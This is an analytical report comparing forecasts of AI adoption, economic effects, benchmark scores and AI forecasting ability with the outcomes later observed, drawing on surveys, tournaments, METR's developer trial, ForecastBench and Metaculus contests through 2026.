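*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares firms' plans to use AI with their later use from 2023 to 2026. Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate. TechInformed reports that firms' answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. It also reports that in the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI, and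 just over 21% were using it two quarters later. Firms in finance and professional services, two of the sectors that use AI most, still underestimated how much their use would grow.

*Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that firms' predictions came within 2 percentage points of actual use on average. A forecast of no change would also have come within about 2 points over six months, because the national share rose by only 3.9 points in the year to September 2025. Firms' plans from late 2025 compare better with a no-change forecast. Use was then between 17% and 18%, and a forecast of no change would have missed by more than 3 points, while firms' plans missed by about 1.

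Firms' plans can also signal a change of pace, and the Economic Innovation Group (EIG) found that they correctly predicted the faster growth of early 2025. A forecaster looking six months ahead could reasonably start from firms' current plans and add a percentage point or two to account for the recent misses. The record is too short to say how long that adjustment will keep working.

### Forecasts for 2030 and beyond

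The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists what share of US work hours generative AI will assist. For 2030, the median expert said 18% and the median member of the public said 10%. A quarter of the experts expected more than 30% that year, and a tenth expected more than 40%. The experts' medians for earlier years, 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027, are listed on Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a small market that reproduces the question. Superforecasters gave answers similar to the experts'.

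For the share of work hours assisted by AI to rise from 4.1% in November 2024 to the experts' forecast of 18% at the end of 2030, its log-odds must grow by 0.022 a month. The share of time that workers say AI saves them has been growing by 0.025 a month in log-odds. If assisted hours grew at that rate, they would reach about 20% by the end of 2030. The experts' forecast is therefore close to a continuation of the current trend, while the public's forecast of 10% implies a marked slowdown.

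The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives a starting value of 4.1% for November 2024, but the text reproduced on Manifold gives 2% for September 2024. A panelist who started from 2% was predicting a ninefold rise, or 0.032 a month, which is faster than the trend in time saved. Starting from 2% would also explain the median forecast of 4% for 2025. If experts had started from 4.1%, that median would mean they expected no growth in a year when use was clearly rising. Before comparing this forecast with a new measurement, a reader should check which of the two estimates the measurement continues.

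Metaculus's Labor Automation Forecasting Hub forecasts employment rather than AI use. Its median forecasts put total US employment 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3% over the decade, so the forecasters expect roughly 7% fewer jobs than the Bureau does by 2035. Metaculus acknowledges that AI may not account for the whole difference. It has asked for separate forecasts that assume AI stops improving, which should help isolate AI's effect, but it hasn't yet published the results.

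The forecasters' reasons resemble the check-and-redo model. One expects few job losses by 2030 because many jobs still need a person for some part that AI can't do, and because cheaper services attract more customers. The same forecaster expects AI's progress to outweigh both effects by 2035. Another thinks new firms built around AI will take several years to displace established ones. The Hub's forecasts also differ from exposure scores. Teachers rank high on exposure, but forecasters expect only a mild decline because schools and parents will want a person in the classroom. Warehouse workers rank low, yet forecasters expect robots to start displacing more of them by 2035.

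### Can economists expect both 61% and 2.5%?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 47% chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match a moderate scenario, in which AI completes programming tasks that take a person five days and runs research laboratories with some supervision. They gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms every software engineer and can manage a company as well as a competent chief executive. These probabilities appear to conflict with the median economist's forecast of only 2.5% annual GDP growth.

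Other groups gave the two scenarios a total similar to the economists' 61%. AI experts gave 62%, the public 59% and superforecasters 55%. The median in every group was 2.5% growth.

The two answers are at least arithmetically compatible. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5%. Suppose growth is 2.0% if progress is slow, in line with the usual medium-term forecasts. For the average over all three scenarios to be 2.5%, growth in the moderate scenario has to be

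(2.5 − 0.39 × 2.0 − 0.14 × 3.5) / 0.47 ≈ 2.6%

This is only a rough check, because it mixes averages with medians. It shows that the economists' position holds only if moderate progress adds about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth.

The adoption forecasts make the economists' forecast of 2.5% growth look reasonable. Suppose AI assists 18% of work hours in 2030, as LEAP's experts expect, and saves time equal to a third of those hours, or 6% of all work (the third is a guess). AI saved 2.2% in early 2026, so the increase would raise output per hour by about 4% over nearly five years, or 0.8 percentage points a year. The economists' 2.5% is 0.5 points above the standard medium-run forecasts and 0.8 above the long-run ones. The true gain could be smaller, because some workers will keep the saved time for themselves, which forecasters on Metaculus call "dark leisure". It could be larger if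 AI speeds up research, which the surveyed economists found the most promising route to growth.

Their forecast of 3.5% growth in a world of rapid progress is harder to accept. Growth at that rate rather than 2.5% would make the economy 25% larger by 2050. But the United States averaged more than 3.5% from 1992 to 2001 without machines that could do nearly all factory work faster than people. Slow adoption might explain such a figure for 2030, when the technology would be new, but it is a weaker explanation for 2050. The economists also cite an ageing population, wars, energy shortages and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country. They were very unsure, giving an 80% interval of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050.

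Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive. Two of these experts could therefore agree on every benchmark score for the next four years and still give very different forecasts of growth.

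## How past forecasts compared with what happened

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four AI benchmarks from Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best system then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022. On that day Google announced a model that scored 50.3%, a level the forecasters had not expected until 2025.

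On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, forecasters expected 57.1% and the best system scored 67.5%. Steinhardt reported that this result and one other fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The other two results fell inside. Systems did slightly better than forecast at recognising actions in videos, and worse than forecast at classifying images altered to fool them.

The size of the MATH error depended heavily on the deadline. If Steinhardt had set it for 29 June, Google's model wouldn't have counted and the forecast would have looked much better, although the forecasters would have been just as wrong about how fast AI was improving.

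### The 2022 tournament and the Mathematical Olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, then argued in teams and revised their answers. FRI reported in September 2025 that participants had underestimated progress, even though Google's MATH result was public for most of the tournament. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved. QuALITY is a test of reading long passages.

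| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached by June 2025 | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached by June 2025 | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached by June 2025 | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the first three rows give the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many such questions. The experts averaged 30% and the superforecasters 12%.

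The forecasts were furthest off on the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a system that solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. The experts had expected this in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. Treated as yes-or-no forecasts for 2025, their answers have Brier scores of 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters.

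Experts did better than superforecasters on all four questions, but FRI found no significant difference between the groups across all the tournament's settled questions. Participants did not underestimate progress in every technology, since both groups expected green hydrogen to become cheap sooner than it has.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

AI Digest's survey for 2025 drew 421 respondents, mostly enthusiasts early in their careers. Their median date for human-level AI was 2030. Epoch AI reports that 90% of them expected it by 2040 and that three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Even this group's median forecast was slightly or clearly too low on four of the five benchmarks.

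| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | After o3's announcement | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

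On RE-Bench, the code that the AI starts with scores 0 and human experts score 1. The result of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. Some respondents predicted more than 1.82, the average of the tasks' theoretical maximum scores. They had probably not looked up this limit.

Measured in log-odds, respondents expected about half the actual progress on Cybench and about twice the actual progress on SWE-bench Verified. They forecast a rise of 1.1 on Cybench, and the actual rise was 2.1. On SWE-bench Verified, their forecast implied a rise of 1.1 from o3's score, and the actual rise was 0.5. In percentage points, the SWE-bench Verified error was much smaller than the 20-point error on Cybench.

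A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. For Cybench, many reasoned that the tasks were hard, without extending the past trend or saying how the difficulty led to their number. Others expected developers not to disclose high scores.

For SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that developers tune their models to it and that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep middle of the curve. Many therefore forecast scores near 90%, where they expected progress to level off. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was puzzled that they failed. It doubted that faulty tasks had held scores down, partly because the many models it had run had together solved 87% of the tasks. But Epoch AI wrote this before OpenAI's audit in February 2026. If the audit is right that a model can honestly solve only about 84% of the tasks, then 80.9% was close to the limit and nobody should have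 forecast 88%. The models Epoch AI ran could still have reached 87% together, because some may have remembered the answers to faulty tasks.

AI Digest didn't update the starting scores it showed respondents until several weeks after the survey opened, so some people started from 55% on SWE-bench Verified when o3 had already reached 71.7%. The outdated scores should have lowered the median forecast, but it was still too high.

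Some well-known forecasters ranked near the top. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly places high in forecasting contests, came 14th. The AI Futures Project reports that three of its own staff, Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, came 10th, 16th and 41st. These three beat most respondents on Cybench and on public concern about AI. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two did worst on RE-Bench, where they had all expected more progress than occurred. But with so few questions, luck could easily move someone dozens of places.

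### Revenue, risk ratings and public concern

Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue (the current rate, scaled up to a year) at the end of 2025. It was $30.4 billion.

AI Digest had shown respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI considers the outdated figure a secondary cause of the low forecasts, because many respondents wrote that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

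The median forecast, however, implies growth by a factor of 3.4, not 3. The total error, a factor of 1.9, can be split in two:

30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

On this calculation, the outdated figure accounts for nearly half of the error, and underestimating growth accounts for the rest. A respondent who noticed the date could have reached $24 billion by applying the same yearly growth to the full 16 months from August 2024. Some respondents may also have confused annualized revenue with total revenue for the year, but only two of the 33 written explanations clearly show this mistake.

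The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores for these median forecasts average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time.

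Epoch AI attributes the forecasting error on weapons to respondents who didn't expect AI to give non-experts meaningful help. That may be too harsh on them, because the question was resolved by OpenAI's rating rather than by a measurement of that help. In the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models, novices with language models completed the core tasks no more often than novices with only the internet.

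The last question was what share of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. The share had been about 0.4%. Respondents expected it to reach 2%, but it reached only 0.625%. Those who forecast more than 5% had expected job losses and safety concerns to alarm the public within the year. Epoch AI suspects that most of the others picked a small round number, so their error may not be strong evidence of how they viewed AI.

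### Five problems out of fifteen

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, FRI asked LEAP's panelists about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast. A quarter of the superforecasters on the panel had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

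The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that the organisers keep changing the problems, so later scores could be lower. Even then, the experts' forecast would still be too low, because the question is about the highest score, which can no longer be below 33%.

A reader's comment under FRI's post points out that the set had only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one, and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14% corresponds to about two problems, so their forecast was about three problems too low. If the 15 problems are a random sample of such problems, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate runs from roughly 15% to 58%. The experts clearly forecast the record badly, but how badly they misjudged the models' ability is much less certain. On a small set that changes every few months, the record also tends to overstate ability, because lucky scores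 can raise it but unlucky ones can't lower it.

### METR's trial of software developers

Most of these errors were underestimates. The best-known overestimate comes from METR's trial, published in July 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

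| Who estimated | Expected change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | −39% |
| Machine-learning researchers, in advance | −38% |
| The developers, in advance | −24% |
| The developers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, although the developers had expected 76. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer, but even a 2% slowdown is far from anybody's forecast. The developers accepted less than 44% of the code the AI generated and spent time checking and cleaning up the rest. They also knew their projects very well, which left the AI less to add.

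The developers still mistakenly believed afterwards that AI had saved them time. Much of the evidence on time savings from AI, including the figures in the previous section, also relies on people's own estimates, which may be wrong in the same way.

METR started a larger study in August 2025. In February 2026 it reported that tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and newly recruited developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these numbers unreliable because some developers refused to take part, no longer wanting to work without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. The study therefore probably missed some of the largest savings. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year before. The people who predicted a saving of nearly 40% in early 2025 were wrong about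 that year's tools, and the later study can't be used to estimate how far off they would be now.

### When will AI match professional forecasters?

This question is a good example because people predicted dates for it in several ways, and much of the evidence has since arrived. FRI's ForecastBench benchmark gives AI systems 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are market questions, taken from forecasting sites such as Manifold and Polymarket. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from data series, such as whether expected inflation will be higher in a year. FRI compares the AI systems' forecasts with the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who answered one set of questions in July 2024.

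Newer models answer different questions than the superforecasters did, so FRI adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price. On the market questions they answered, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market price scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173.

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, put the best model, GPT-4.5, at 0.101 and the superforecasters at 0.081 across both kinds of question. The best models' scores had been improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending a straight line gave parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. (Starting from GPT-4.5's own score at its release in February 2025, the same pace would give May 2026. GPT-4.5 was evidently ahead of the fitted line.)

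FRI also put the question to LEAP's panelists, and in February 2026 Metaculus (2026) published a projection for its own Pro Forecasters.

| Source of the date | What AI has to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| FRI's straight line | Match the superforecasters on ForecastBench | November 2026 |
| LEAP's superforecasters | Beat them on ForecastBench | 2028 |
| LEAP's experts | Beat them on ForecastBench | 2030 |
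| LEAP's public | Beat them on ForecastBench | 2033 |
| Metaculus' projection | Surpass Metaculus' Pro Forecasters | mid-2027 |

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many who gave an early date for AI beating the human score also thought it would mean little. One panelist noted that with new systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually beat the score by chance. Another expected the last stretch to be "brutally hard" because it requires good calibration on many unusual kinds of questions.

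In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system came closest, followed by those from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into parts, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models.

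If that counts as parity, the straight line was about four months late. It also did well on dataset and market questions separately. Bastani and colleagues had projected parity on dataset questions for June 2026, and it came in May. They had projected parity on market questions for March, and Cassi first ranked above the superforecasters at the end of June. The panelists' dates are harder to judge because they are for beating the superforecasters, and FRI considers the results more consistent with parity than with a lead. But the experts' date of 2030 and the public's date of 2033 already look late.

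FRI's test found no statistically significant difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters (*p* = 0.41), but this doesn't show that they are equally good. FRI also warns that it last surveyed superforecasters in 2024 and that the statistical link between old and new questions becomes less reliable over time. It planned to survey superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

### The dispute over copied prices

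Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) raised three main objections. First, the superforecasters had worked largely alone and answered once, although they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Second, anyone could settle many so-called market questions from a database, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and few clients would pay for the answers. Third, AI systems might be copying market prices.

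The third objection is well founded. FRI shows competing systems the market price from about ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complained that FRI's July post didn't mention this.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum post with published code, worked out what copying would earn. ForecastBench converts the adjusted Brier score to an index on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. These are the scores on market questions in August 2026:

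| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| FRI's test models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price as shown | 70.9 |
| Median superforecaster forecast | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Good Judgment was therefore right about most systems. Three-quarters of the leaderboard entries would have done as well or better by submitting the market price. But copying prices can't fully explain Cassi's score, and the superforecasters had seen the prices too. One of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

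It is uncertain whether Cassi's system adds any information beyond the market price. When Dominus corrected for having tested 527 entries, none had demonstrably beaten the market. Without the correction, both Cassi's system and the superforecasters had. Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because others had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the standard of comparison. But FRI named Cassi's system because it topped the leaderboard, so it may have been selected partly by luck.

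Dominus also found that the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points between April and August 2026, though their forecasts hadn't changed. FRI rescales the index as the pool of questions gets harder, so a system's August score is not on the same scale as the superforecasters' April score.

The objection about question types has not yet been fully answered. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market while superforecasters beat it. In September 2025, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, when the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but it makes only eight such decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions.

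### Metaculus' contests

Metaculus runs contests that avoid some of these problems, because people and AI systems, which Metaculus calls bots, answer the same new questions. Ten Pro Forecasters can see and discuss each other's forecasts, but the bots can't see them. Metaculus combines the ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another. It picks the bots by their results on separate questions, so that a bot can't get onto the team through a lucky run in the main contest.

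For a yes-or-no question that turns out yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A score of −20 means that when the Pros gave 80% to what happened, the bots gave about 65%. At −1.25, they gave 79%.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
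| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result, based on 99 questions, in September 2026. The Pros' lead of 1.25 points isn't statistically significant. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported an even smaller lead. (The interval in the last row follows from Wilson's *p*-value of 0.935.) In July, Good Judgment had cited Metaculus' earlier contests as evidence that human professionals were far ahead, but these results have made that argument out of date.

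A forecaster who extended the trend from the first four contests would have expected the bots to fall further behind. Bastani and colleagues used ForecastBench's data and expected the bots to catch up within about a year, which was much closer to what happened. The results of the four contests had such wide intervals that they were compatible with almost any trend.

The bots look weaker when forecasters are compared individually rather than as teams. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. The Pros also won 64% of the spring questions, though the bots tended to win by larger margins. The team scores were closer partly because combining ten forecasts cancels some of their errors. In a related complaint, a reader commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's October post that comparing one model with the median of many superforecasters is unfair to the model.

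Part of the bots' gain came from the software around the models. Metaculus enters simple bots that search the news and run one standard prompt. The best one came 2nd of 96 in the April to June 2025 contest but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026, so custom research programs had overtaken them. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models such as ChatGPT are about six months behind the specialised systems.

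Other claims of parity deserve less weight. Some earlier papers tested AI on questions that had already been resolved, and *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that the systems may have seen the answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* repeats a founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market, but founders whose systems lost money have little reason to talk about it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes high placings in open tournaments as "more like exhibition results". A year earlier, the same forecaster doubted that AI could compete, but he now considers AI close to human performance.

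### Who was wrong, and in which direction

Of the 14 settled forecasts in this section about benchmarks or the Olympiad, 12 were too low, though those for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were only barely too low. The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and the altered images were too high. Outside tests, people underestimated AI revenue but overestimated public concern about AI and the time it would save experienced developers.

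No group was the most accurate on every question. Experts beat superforecasters on the AI questions from 2022, but LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to beat superforecasters at forecasting sooner than its experts did, and the earlier date now looks closer to the truth. In METR's trial, the outside experts were further off than the developers. AI Digest's respondents have the best record on benchmarks, but they forecast only one year ahead, while participants in the 2022 tournament forecast three years ahead. The respondents who took the 2025 survey after o3's announcement had also just seen how quickly scores could rise.

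The 14 forecasts aren't independent, because MATH and MMLU each appear twice and a few advances affected many of the scores. Language models became much better at mathematics in 2022, and from late 2024 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, raised scores on mathematics, programming and hacking together. If forecasters' errors on the 2025 survey's five benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 (an assumed figure), the five would count as only 1.2 independent benchmarks by the formula used earlier for related test questions. The 14 forecasts may amount to two or three separate surprises, all in the same direction, which could happen by luck. If all 14 were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of at least 12 being too low would be less than 1%. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

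The choice of questions matters as much as their number. Organisers tend to pick well-known benchmarks that still have low scores, and developers work hardest on well-known benchmarks, so this record probably contains more fast-rising scores than a random selection would. AI Digest deliberately chose tests related to AI research, where it thought fast progress would matter most. In Metaculus' spring contest, the bots beat the Pros by 3.5 points on numerical questions and lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions. These differences come from few questions, but if they are real, the bots would have won a contest of just those two types if more than 42% of the questions had been numerical.

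None of the settled forecasts were about a win rate against professionals or an automation rate. AI Digest's question about the Remote Labor Index will be the first in this report to test forecasts of an automation rate, and it stays open until 31 December 2026.
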